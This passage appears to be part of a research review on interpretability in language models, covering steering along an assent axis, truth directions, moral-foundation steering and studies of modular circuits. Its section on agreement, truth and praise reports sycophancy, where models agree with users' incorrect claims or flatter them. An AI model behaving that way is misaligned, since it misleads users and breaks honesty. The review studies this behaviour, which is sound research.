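Contradictory reasoning is the more relevant pattern here, because the model states the fact correctly but gives the wrong verdict. When asked whether "ice" comes before "house", Qwen2.5-14B under strong steering wrote that "h" comes before "i" and that "house" therefore comes first, but then answered "right". Under the same steering, Qwen2.5-32B wrote that "i" comes before "h", so it got the fact wrong too. Qwen2.5-7B answered this question incorrectly even without steering, so steering did not cause every false argument in these experiments.

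The increase in coherent hallucinations on TruthfulQA appeared in all eight models. The results on the alphabetical task come from only four models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, because the researchers excluded models that scored below 80% without steering.

General damage to the model's reasoning can't alone explain these results, because it should not depend on which answer is correct. In these tasks, the same push helped when it was toward the correct answer and harmed when it was not. A strong enough push in any direction might still damage reasoning, and the researchers report no comparison with random directions.

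The effect extended to open-ended arguments. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B to evaluate 30 debatable claims critically, and its reasoning and conclusions both moved with the push. Another model judged 66.7% of the arguments sound when Qwen was pushed hardest to oppose the claims, but only 36.7% when it was pushed hardest to support them. The choice of claims may partly explain this gap, because eight of the 30 were conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, which are hard to support without stating something false.

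### Does the axis only encode "yes"?

A simpler explanation is that the axis represents an affirmative answer. "Support", "positive", "right" and "yes" are all affirmative, so a direction that made them more likely would affect every task above without any shared evaluation of goodness and truth. The reasoning experiments can't rule this out, because a push towards "yes" would also produce bad arguments whenever the correct answer was "no".

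The controls rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the axis just raises the probability of one token. The value task used the letters A and B, the headline task used M and N, and both had versions with ratings from 0 to 9. A preference for the first option doesn't explain the results either, because the researchers varied the order of the words in the word-pair task and still found an effect.

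The transfer between letters and ratings is stronger than in Feldhus and colleagues' study, where a direction taken from yes-or-no prompts about similarity failed to raise similarity ratings. However, Lu and colleagues chose layers where the axes from the two formats matched well, and used only steering strengths at which the answers in both versions of the value task moved steadily in the expected direction. Success on the value task is therefore partly a result of these choices. They did not use the headline task to make these choices, so its results are better evidence.

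The word pairs are the best evidence that the axis encodes more than agreement, since choosing "healthy" over "unhealthy" affirms no claim. But about a third of the negative words are the positive word with a negating prefix, as in "incorrect" and "unfair". An axis that discouraged negation would also favour the positive word in those pairs. The paper does not give separate results for pairs without such a prefix, such as "love" and "hate", which would settle the question.

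The missing control is a question to which answering "yes" rejects the statement, such as "Is this statement wrong?" Pushing along the axis should make the model answer "no" to this question if the axis encodes acceptance of the statement, and "yes" if it encodes affirmation. Jang and colleagues used such reversed questions to remove the expression subspace, the directions that depend on how the answer is requested.

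Other experiments show that models can separate truth from affirmative wording. Earlier work, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on, found one direction for truth and another for whether a statement contains a negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced both through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probe almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones (its AUROC was close to zero).

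At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a statement is negated explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a direction that does not reverse explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the second direction explained more. The result shows that a study using only affirmative statements, such as the letter-order task, can easily confuse truth with wording, although negation in a statement is not the same as a negative answer.

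### Agreement, truth and praise

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them, challenges the idea of a single axis more directly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's correct claim, agreeing with an incorrect one, and praising the user. It used only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance could not explain the agreement with false claims.

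The direction for each behaviour is the model's average activations with the behaviour minus its average activations without it. Cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

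Steering confirmed the separation. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model agree with more incorrect claims but barely changed its agreement with correct ones or its use of praise. The effects were also mostly selective in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the repeated claim is true. Plausibly, the early layers register agreement and later ones add information about truth. Assent and truth would then be at least partly separate, which fits the finding that the Valence-Assent Axis follows a model's answers more closely than it follows the facts. Praise is a weaker test of valence, because telling a user "You are brilliant" is different from judging that an outcome is good.

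These results don't exclude a shared axis, because two directions can share a component and still differ enough to be steered selectively. Lu and colleagues also accept that their axis is not identical to the directions for individual tasks. The evidence supports a partly shared signal for a favourable or accepting answer, alongside more specific signals for truth, agreement and praise.

### What would happen to plain recall?

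Lu and colleagues predict that the axis should have little influence when a prompt, such as "3 + 8 = ?", does not require a stance. They did not test this, but it bears on whether a model can lose its judgment and keep its knowledge. If the prediction is correct, a model without the axis should still produce "Canberra" when completing a sentence about Australia's capital. It should certainly fail to tell a true claim about the capital from a false one. If asked whether the capital is Canberra or Sydney, it should fail only if that choice also requires assent.

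Scores on CREAK and StrategyQA should then fall towards chance, while PopQA completions should hardly change, so recall on PopQA after ablation is a useful test of the prediction. MMLU lies between them because its questions require choosing among options but not accepting or rejecting a single claim.

Recall may not be completely protected from pressure to agree. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small set of early attention heads carries a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases the retrieval of the answer. If a user says they think Australia's capital is Sydney, pressure to agree may therefore affect what the model recalls as well as its later decision about what to say. This should matter less in a bare completion, which contains no opinion to agree with.

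Truth signals may also help with ordinary prediction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a one-layer toy model that is given one statement and must then recall a second fact. The model develops a truth direction and uses it to adjust its confidence in the second fact according to whether the first statement was true, although its task does not include judging truth. If large models do something similar, removing the direction could make recall less confident after a series of true statements, even though the facts are still stored.

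The Valence-Assent Axis comes entirely from prompts that ask for a judgment, so it may also take a different form when a model is only continuing a text. Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to assess correctness substantially changed the geometry of its truth directions. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to steer along the axis, or remove it, and measure how this affects both completion and verification of the same facts.

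### Steering an axis and deleting a component

A shared axis can coexist with a separable judge circuit, because several components can write to the same axis. Steering shows how later layers respond when a signal changes, while ablation shows which components the model needs to produce or use that signal.

Suppose one attention head adds +2 along an axis for a true claim and −2 for a false one, and another adds +2 along the same axis for a favourable review and −2 for a hostile one. Each head is active only during its own task. Later layers answer yes if the total along the axis is positive and no if it is negative.

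| Intervention | Questions about truth | Questions about reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 along the axis | Always "true" | Always "favourable" |
| Delete the truth head | Chance | Unchanged |
| Delete the review head | Unchanged | Chance |
| Remove the axis | Chance | Chance |

Steering affects both tasks, so it suggests one mechanism. Deleting the heads produces a double dissociation, so it suggests two. Both results are correct, because the tasks share an output channel but have different inputs. The last row corresponds to removing the part of each vector that lies along the axis:

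h′ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the axis tests whether both tasks need it. Steering does not, because a model might respond strongly to an artificial push along a direction that it rarely relies on. One component could also write truth along one axis and value along another, in which case steering would separate the tasks but deleting the component would damage both.

The Valence-Assent Axis is therefore compatible with a judge circuit that engineers could remove while leaving recall intact, and also with separate circuits for truth and value that converge on the axis later. Lu and colleagues selected layers that were, on average, 59% of the way through the eight models. This is close to the 58% depth at which Mukherjee and Sitaram could first reliably flip a verdict in the median judge. One would expect different evaluations to converge around this depth, but the two studies used different tasks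 and the match could be a coincidence.

If judgments of truth and of value pass through a shared axis, deleting that axis, or the components that read from it, should damage both. The model should still be able to check facts if an engineer deletes only the components that assess reviews.

### Steering moral values

Moral judgment is a harder case, because a model can encode the fact that an act breaks a promise or harms someone without producing a judgment of how wrong it is. Two studies of how models represent such distinctions use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account in which moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

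Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied those five foundations in 14 models from four families (Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral). They started with short scenarios written by psychologists, such as someone laughing at a student who forgets her lines, and used GPT-5-mini to expand each category to about 200 scenarios. For each foundation, they took a model's average activations on breaches of that foundation and subtracted its average activations on breaches of ordinary social convention.

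They tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In the seven models without post-training, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed some separation, from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The smallest differences are slight, but the results indicate that models acquire moral distinctions from predicting text, before any training as assistants.

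The researchers then steered the models while the models answered a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. Each push was at most 20% of the typical length of the model's vectors. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the score for the chosen foundation rose and fell almost linearly with the push.

That number is less impressive than it looks. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the strongest response that met their criteria. Small pushes in almost any direction change a network's output roughly in proportion to their size, so a random direction would probably also produce a straight line with a positive slope in some layer. They don't report steering with random directions as a control.

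In a more informative test, they steered 14 models along the difference between care and authority and measured how the models' answers to a separate questionnaire about personal values changed. Across six measures and all 14 models, 76% of the changes went in the direction that moral psychology predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The measures overlap, so the 84 results are not independent. On a question about political views, only four of the 14 models' answers changed as predicted.

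The same study comes closest to testing whether changing moral verdicts damages knowledge. The researchers gave 11 of the steered models 2,000 MMLU questions. Within the range of steering strengths used for the questionnaire, accuracy never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points, and in nine models it fell by less than one. One of the nine, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored only 26.5% without steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

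The effects on the questionnaire were also small, so the dissociation may be less clean than it looks. The slopes imply that the strongest push moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale and Mistral-7B-Instruct by about 0.52. The questionnaire is also the more sensitive measure. Its score is an expected rating, so it changes with any shift in probability, while MMLU accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the most likely.

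Larger steering effects may come with some loss of exam performance. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many specific features, each active on few texts, and combined the ten features closest to each moral direction. In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering with this combination shifted questionnaire responses more than steering with the original direction. MMLU accuracy fell by up to 3.45 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but by no more than 1.3 in the other three models. So steering can change the values a model expresses with little loss of exam performance, at least when the change is small. Post-training made the moral directions more effective in some model families and less effective in others.

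### Moral concepts without moral verdicts

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied how the representations of different moral concerns relate to each other in three OLMo models. The study added a sixth moral foundation, liberty, and trained a probe for each foundation to distinguish 32 moral sentences from matched neutral ones.

In OLMo-2 1B, the six probe directions for the moral foundations had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. The average would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if the foundations were unrelated. Six non-moral probes built in the same way, for properties such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, had an average similarity of 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but related.

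That common part could be specifically moral or just the emotional charge of descriptions of wrongdoing. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this open because the study had no matched set of emotional but non-moral concepts. This is the main uncertainty about how these results relate to the Valence-Assent Axis. If the common part is emotional, it might belong to a general scale of good and bad, while the rest of each direction identifies the kind of wrong.

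Yu and colleagues checked the sentiment of their scenarios and found no consistent negative tilt. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score was +0.21 for loyalty, −0.19 for authority and +0.01 for social conventions. But their tool scores sentiment largely from individual words, so it can miss disapproval that depends on the situation. For example, it might score a sentence about laughing at someone's misfortune too positively because "laughing" is a cheerful word.

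Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 dilemmas that each set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of pain. The two relevant foundation directions accounted for an average of 11.8% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4.4% for unrelated foundations, and the two contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the conflict without having resolved it, and that moral comprehension "may precede and be separable from" moral judgment.

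The equal contributions are weak evidence for that conclusion. The probes learned to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, and each dilemma involves both foundations, so even a simple detector of moral topics would respond to both. Nobody asked the models what the nurse should have done, and the study averaged activations over the whole text, so it could have missed a verdict that appears only when the model has to answer.

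The causal tests are preliminary. In OLMo-2 7B, removing a moral foundation's direction harmed continuations about that foundation more than continuations about others, and the difference grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, which grew as more of it was added. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that, without random directions for comparison, these results can't show how much of the effect is specific to morality. The tests also measure what the model writes about a topic, not whether it judges the topic favorably.

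Models can therefore represent moral concepts when no one asks for a verdict, but neither study shows that models would keep these concepts if they lost the ability to reach a verdict. To test this, researchers could ablate a model's judging components, then ask it which moral concern an act violates and how wrong the act is. If the model still identified cruelty as harm and treason as betrayal, but its ratings of wrongness no longer depended on the act, the ablation would have impaired moral judgment while leaving moral knowledge intact. A second ablation that impaired identification but not rating would rule out the possibility that the first result arose only because rating is harder.

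## Do language models divide into functional modules at all?

Davies's argument relies on an odds calculation whose result depends partly on how likely separate parts seemed before the experiment. If language models usually develop separate parts for different abilities, a claim that knowledge and judgment are separate needs less evidence than if they rarely do. Most research on whether models develop such parts looks at abilities that the human brain handles in different regions, such as language and logic.

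### Four kinds of task in six large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest search for modules in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, which they sorted into four domains that neuroscientists associate with separate brain networks.

Every task consists of pairs of slightly different prompts with different right answers. To estimate each MLP neuron's effect on the model's preference for the right answer, the researchers multiplied the difference in the neuron's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of that preference. PEAP, the method used to find judge circuits, makes the same kind of estimate for connections. The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced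 those neurons' activations with their values from the other prompt in the pair.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair | Accuracy lost in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys" needs "are", "The key" needs "is" | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 86 + 15, 86 + 16 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck floats, an iron chain sinks | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
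| Social reasoning | 9 | A winner feels joyful, a loser feels sad | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Across all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the neurons came from another task in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from a different domain. The 25.9-point average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain were weighted equally, the average would be 19.1 points.

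Language is the most clearly separated domain. Disabling neurons from the other three domains lowered language scores by only 0.4 points, so the dissociation runs in both directions. The separation is weak for social reasoning. Disabling its own neurons lowered its scores by 7.9 points, disabling neurons from other domains lowered them by 3.7, and neither of the two comparisons for this domain was statistically significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

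The size of the losses depends heavily on the type of ablation. Values from the opposite prompt push the model towards the wrong answer, as resampling ablation often does. When Han and colleagues used mean ablation on Qwen2.5-32B instead, the loss fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.9 within social reasoning. Losses in other domains remained smaller, at 0.6 points each. The neurons are therefore selective, but they are not a whole module, because the model keeps most of the ability without them.

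The choice of prompts also hides some shared components. A neuron that helps the model read English will respond almost identically to "The keys" and "The key", so it will get a low score for the task even if the task depends on it. The method finds neurons that affect which answer the model gives, but tends to miss those that both answers require.

### Are the domains real?

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Physical tasks mention materials and social tasks mention feelings, so a model might group them by topic without having separate mechanisms for reasoning about each domain.

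Han and colleagues first checked this with GPT-2. It scored 77% on the language tasks but only 3–9% on the three kinds of reasoning, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Its neurons for language formed a distinct group, but those for the three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly. The data alone therefore do not produce all four groups. But if GPT-2 processes the two prompts in a pair almost identically, scores based on the difference between them will be mostly noise, however the model is organised. The comparison is therefore a useful check on the method but weaker evidence that modules appear as models learn to reason.

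A second check compared grouping tasks by their shared neurons with grouping them by sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole prompt. Shared neurons recovered the four domains with an agreement of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while embeddings gave 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for the embeddings. But the effect was about a third as large as with the simplest control, which only counts shared words, so some of the grouping probably reflects subject matter.

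Shared templates may contribute too. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two worked examples followed by a new case. Feldhus and colleagues found that just renaming a label in a prompt changed much of a judge circuit, so some of the neurons these seven tasks share may respond to the layout.

The four domains did not include factual recall or evaluation, and the tasks closest to them are spread across all four. Naming the category sapphires belong to counts as language, knowing that charcoal absorbs light counts as physical reasoning, and deciding whether a syllogism is valid counts as formal reasoning. The two tasks that involve judging whether an act is moral or socially appropriate are in the social domain, where the evidence for a module is weakest. The results therefore don't show whether a model uses one set of neurons for all evaluation or evaluates each subject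 with the neurons for that subject.

Han and colleagues' explanation for the modules would predict a split between knowledge and judgment. They suggest that separate neurons keep computations from interfering when a model needs several at once, as when predicting the end of a detective novel requires grammar, deduction and an understanding of motives. Verification needs a fact and a verdict at once, so those computations should separate too. Armstrong and colleagues' explanation, that modules form only where the training text uses different tokens, predicts no such split. Physical and social reasoning separate even within ordinary English, which counts against the strict version of their claim, but neither group varied the training to test its explanation.

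### Grammar, facts and a backbone of MLPs

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* reports less clear-cut results in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It compares five tasks about linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five about using language in the world. One of the latter tests only recall, asking the model to complete "France, whose capital," with "Paris".

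For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced the value of every connection outside it with the value from a corrupted prompt. These circuits contained between 0.4% and 4.8% of the model's connections on average. If form had its own module, circuits for form tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with circuits for other tasks. The median overlap was 15% between two form tasks and 11% between a form task and another kind of task. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task, overlapped by only 43%.

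Every circuit included every MLP in the model, and links between MLPs made up 69% of the connections that all the tasks shared. These shared connections ran through the whole depth of the network, so they were not just an early stage for reading the prompt. Excluding them from the comparison lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%.

A second test gave more support to a division. The researchers ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it preserved. It typically preserved 11% when both tasks were form tasks, 14% when neither was, and 1–5% when only one was. These percentages are low, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five form tasks ended up in the same group. The separation was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components or with single dimensions of a component's output.

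In the main analysis, the two capital-city tasks formed their own group, separate from grammar and from tasks such as remembering which box holds the apple. Recalling a fact thus seems to depend on partly different connections from following the information in a prompt. This modestly supports treating recall as a separate ability, but the evidence covers only one kind of fact, and none of the tasks required the model to evaluate anything.

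### Methods from neurology

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network by comparing how the brain responds to sentences and to strings of invented words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same comparison to language models. They recorded the residual stream after each layer while a model read 240 sentences and 240 nonsense strings. They then selected the 1% of units (individual numbers in the residual stream vectors) that most consistently responded more strongly to sentences.

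Ablating these units severely damaged language in all ten models tested, while ablating random units had little effect. After the targeted ablation, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were ablated instead.

The researchers then looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. In just three of ten models, ablating the reasoning units impaired difficult mathematics more than ablating random units did. A similar test gave a positive result for the social units in four of ten. These results are weak evidence against such units, because the study used one benchmark per ability, only ten stories of each kind for the social comparison, and no model with more than 13 billion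 parameters.

The positive result for language also has a problem. Some units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and setting those activations to zero disrupts everything the model does. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* argues that a search for large differences in activation will tend to pick out these units. Random units with similarly large activations would have been a better control.

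These experiments also can't show a double dissociation involving the language units. As AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without those units can't understand its input, so it fails every task posed in words. Removing them damaged ratings of grammatical acceptability and sentiment much more than performance on two tests of inference, but the ratings may have suffered because the model couldn't understand the text, not because it lost a separate capacity for judgment.

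Han and colleagues found the reverse, with language neurons that barely affected other domains. The two results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Comparing sentences with gibberish selects whatever a model needs for reading. Comparing "The keys" with "The key" selects what it needs to choose between a plural and a singular verb, and a model that has lost only that can still follow a question about physics.

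In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. A larger language model then checked 112,426 outputs and 6,000 texts by people with and without aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, for symptoms of the condition.

Damaged models showed every symptom on the list but combined them differently from patients. In a smaller set labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human samples fitted one of the classical syndromes, compared with none of the 255 model samples. Among patients and controls, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the models. Model outputs often got stuck in repetition (43.4%, compared with 10.9% of human texts) but almost never showed word-finding difficulty (0.3%, compared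 with 22.2%). Part of the repetition occurred because the researchers always chose the most probable token when generating text.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after damage to MLPs, only slightly more often than the 56.8% after damage to attention, though the mix of symptoms also differed reliably. This is evidence against a human-like division of language, but weaker evidence against modules in general. A weight matrix serves thousands of neurons, so damaging one may be like removing a thin slice from every region of the brain at once.

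Roll and colleagues also found that damage beyond about 70% of a model's depth had almost no effect on its language. Vasava and Jiang could not read a model's rating until about that depth or later, so damage there might remove the model's ratings and still let it write normally.

### Removing a verdict on logic

The closest parallel to removing judgment while sparing facts comes from work on logic. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B to label short arguments as valid (1) or invalid (2). For example, if a desk is pink whenever it is cool, it is invalid to conclude that the desk is cool because it is pink.

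They looked for a small subspace of one layer's activations that could support these answers alone. If the columns of a matrix U span the subspace, and μ is the layer's average activation on neutral text, the two interventions are:

keep only the subspace: h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

remove only the subspace: h′ = μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Both are forms of mean ablation. The researchers adjusted U until a model restricted to the subspace gave nearly the same answers about validity as the intact model. In the middle layers, two of Qwen's 4,096 dimensions and one of Gemma's 3,840 were enough.

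Removing the subspace lowered accuracy on new arguments from 99% to 51%, which is chance. Accuracy fell similarly on types of phrasing that the search had never used and on arguments made of invented words. It hardly changed on MMLU exam questions, remembering a list of words, and multiplication. Keeping only the subspace preserved 96–99% accuracy on validity but reduced the other tasks to chance or below.

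Deciding whether an argument is valid is a judgment, and MMLU requires world knowledge, so this is the general kind of dissociation that would separate the two. The controls for expression are also unusually good. Most of the other tasks, including a two-option form of MMLU, also required an answer of 1 or 2, so the model had not simply lost the ability to produce those digits. The exception was Qwen's last tested layer, where removing the subspace reduced MMLU accuracy to 0% when the options were 1 and 2 but did no harm when they were A and B. A researcher who tested only the late layers with one format would have concluded that the subspace handled logic, when it actually handled the output of those digits.

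The reverse half of the dissociation is less impressive, because keeping only one dimension was bound to ruin the other tasks. A single dimension that encodes whether an argument is valid can't also encode the answers to multiplication problems and history questions. Probes could already decode validity almost perfectly at around these layers, and all the earlier layers were intact. The subspace may therefore hold the result of the inference, while the computation that produced it happens in earlier layers and may be shared with other abilities.

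The model's loss of verdicts was also narrow. It could still pick the right answer from two options on MMLU, so it had not lost judgment in general. Under both interventions, the model also did worse at saying whether a statement followed from a chain of facts about invented categories. That task requires deduction, as the validity test does, but it also requires a true-or-false verdict, and the experiment can't show which requirement caused the drop. Repeating the experiment with false claims about capitals and with ratings of reviews would show how far the subspace's role extends.

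### Reporting a value and reasoning with it

Another experiment distinguishes between a model stating a fact and using it. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a sorting rule: blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. They could then ask for the colour or the recipient.

They trained one subspace so that replacing its contents with those from another prompt would change the reported colour, and a second so that replacing its contents would change the recipient.

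| Subspace trained on | Qwen: colour changed | Qwen: recipient changed | Falcon3: colour changed | Falcon3: recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| Recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

Altering the first subspace made Qwen2.5-3B report the new colour every time, but the model still sorted the object by the old one. Applying Saha and colleagues' double-dissociation index to these changes would give 1.00 − 0.32 = 0.68 for Qwen and 0.51 for Falcon3-3B. A third model, Pythia-2.8B, couldn't apply the rule, so its results were uninformative. Each figure comes from a single training run.

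If stored facts behave in the same way, someone could edit a model to output Sydney as Australia's capital and find that it still marks "Canberra" as correct. That would fit Elhelo and colleagues' finding that models encode a fact separately for different formats. But the colours here were in the prompt, and a model may process stored facts differently.

The main result of the same paper is evidence against the idea that a trained subspace can separate any two things. Steele and colleagues trained subspaces to control an object's colour in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, then applied them unchanged to others, such as a painting, a belief or the past. Transfer scored 0.71 to 0.89 across three models, where 0 is the result for a random subspace and 1 is the result for a subspace trained on the target context. They thus used the same technique to find separate mechanisms for one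 question and a largely shared mechanism for another.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Unit | What replaces it | Parameters | Separation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Neurons inside MLPs | Value from a similar prompt | 24–123 billion | Clear in three domains, weak in one |
| *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* | Mainly connections | Value from a similar prompt | 2–8 billion | Slight by overlap, clearer by function |
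| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Units of the residual stream | Zero | Up to 13 billion | Language in all models, other abilities in a few |
| Roll and colleagues | Weight matrices | Zero | Mainly 1 billion | Small differences, unlike human ones |
| Kean and Boix-Adsera | Subspaces | Average | 8–12 billion | Clear for one kind of verdict |
| Steele and colleagues | Subspaces | Value from another prompt | About 3 billion | Clear in one model, partial in another |

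Much of the disagreement comes from studies using different units of analysis. All the tasks in the study of connections used every MLP, so the MLPs look shared when treated as whole components. Han and colleagues looked at the neurons inside the MLPs, of which a single layer of Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648, and found that different domains relied mostly on different neurons. These findings can both be true of the same model. Subspaces are a still finer unit, since two abilities can use the same neurons in different combinations. Whether knowledge and judgment are modular therefore depends on the unit being analyzed.

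The threshold matters almost as much. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The last two columns show the accuracy lost in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Loss within a domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
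| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

With the top 5% of neurons, the overlaps are close to the 15% and 11% that the study of connections found for grammar. The match may be partly a coincidence, because one study counts neurons and the other counts connections, and larger sets overlap more by chance. But it suggests that the two studies differ more in how many components they count than in what they found about the models. The study of connections kept adding connections until a circuit could do most of the task, so its circuits include general-purpose parts that a list of the most influential neurons leaves out.

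Even at the strictest thresholds, tasks in different domains share some of their top neurons. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means that tasks in different domains share about 6%. Random sets of that size would share about 0.1%.

In the table, a small ablation is selective but leaves most of the ability in place. An ablation large enough to abolish the ability will probably reach neurons that other abilities need. If judgment follows the same trade-off, an engineer who wants to remove it would need more than one ablation to find out how much knowledge is lost for a given loss of judgment.

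The evidence that larger models divide more clearly into modules is mixed. The largest models gave the clearest modules, and GPT-2 gave the least clear. But among Han and colleagues' six models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them did not rise with size. It was highest, at 5.9, in a model with 32 billion parameters, and was 4.3 in the model with 123 billion. Clear dissociations also appeared in subspaces of models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Size may matter mainly because a model has to be able to do a task before anyone can locate the parts responsible.

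The choice of tasks also affects the result. Eight of Han and colleagues' 20 formal tasks cover the same four kinds of arithmetic, once in symbols and once in words, so we would expect them to share neurons. The study of connections used more varied tasks and found low overlap except between tasks that closely resembled each other. Judgment tasks that all asked for a rating from 1 to 5 would probably look like a module because of their similarity, whether or not the model had a general evaluator.

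Han and colleagues' method could test knowledge and judgment directly, because it needs only pairs of prompts with different right answers. The pairs for recall could be about the capitals of two countries. The pairs for evaluation could use a favourable and a hostile review, with some evaluations given as ratings and others in words. If evaluations of grammar, reviews and moral acts shared more neurons with one another than with recall of facts on the same subjects, that would be good evidence for a judgment module. If each kind of evaluation instead shared more neurons with recall of facts on its own subject, judgment would be distributed across the model's other abilities, and no single ablation could remove it cleanly.

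## Why do model families differ?

Feldhus and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B lost more accuracy on exam questions when they switched off its Latent Evaluator than when they switched off an equal number of random components. The Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B and even the larger Gemma-3-27B did not. Feldhus and colleagues list four possible causes of the contrast between Qwen and Gemma, none of which they tested: attention sparsity, the placement of normalisation, pretraining data and post-training.

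### How each cause could mix or separate abilities

Attention sparsity means that some heads can attend only to recent tokens. Gemma 3 models have five "local" layers for every "global" one (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Heads in a local layer attend to a window of 1,024 tokens, while heads in a global layer can attend to the whole text. Only one layer in six can therefore retrieve distant information directly. If several abilities need distant information, they may share the heads in those few layers, and damage to these heads would then harm all of those abilities. But sparsity could also separate abilities, because local layers that never handle distant information might specialise in something else.

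Sparsity can hardly matter during the experiments themselves. Grammar-rating and exam prompts are usually much shorter than 1,024 tokens, so local heads can attend to the whole prompt. Gemma-3-12B's losses on exam questions came largely from the three attention heads in its Latent Evaluator, all of them in the last three of the model's 48 layers. Since the layer pattern starts with a local layer and repeats every six layers, two of these heads are in local layers and one is in a global layer. Sparsity could still have shaped the model during training, which used sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. Local and global layers also encode token positions on different scales, which could affect even short prompts.

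Normalisation rescales a vector to keep its size stable. All three families use a version called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = g × x / √(average of xᵢ²)

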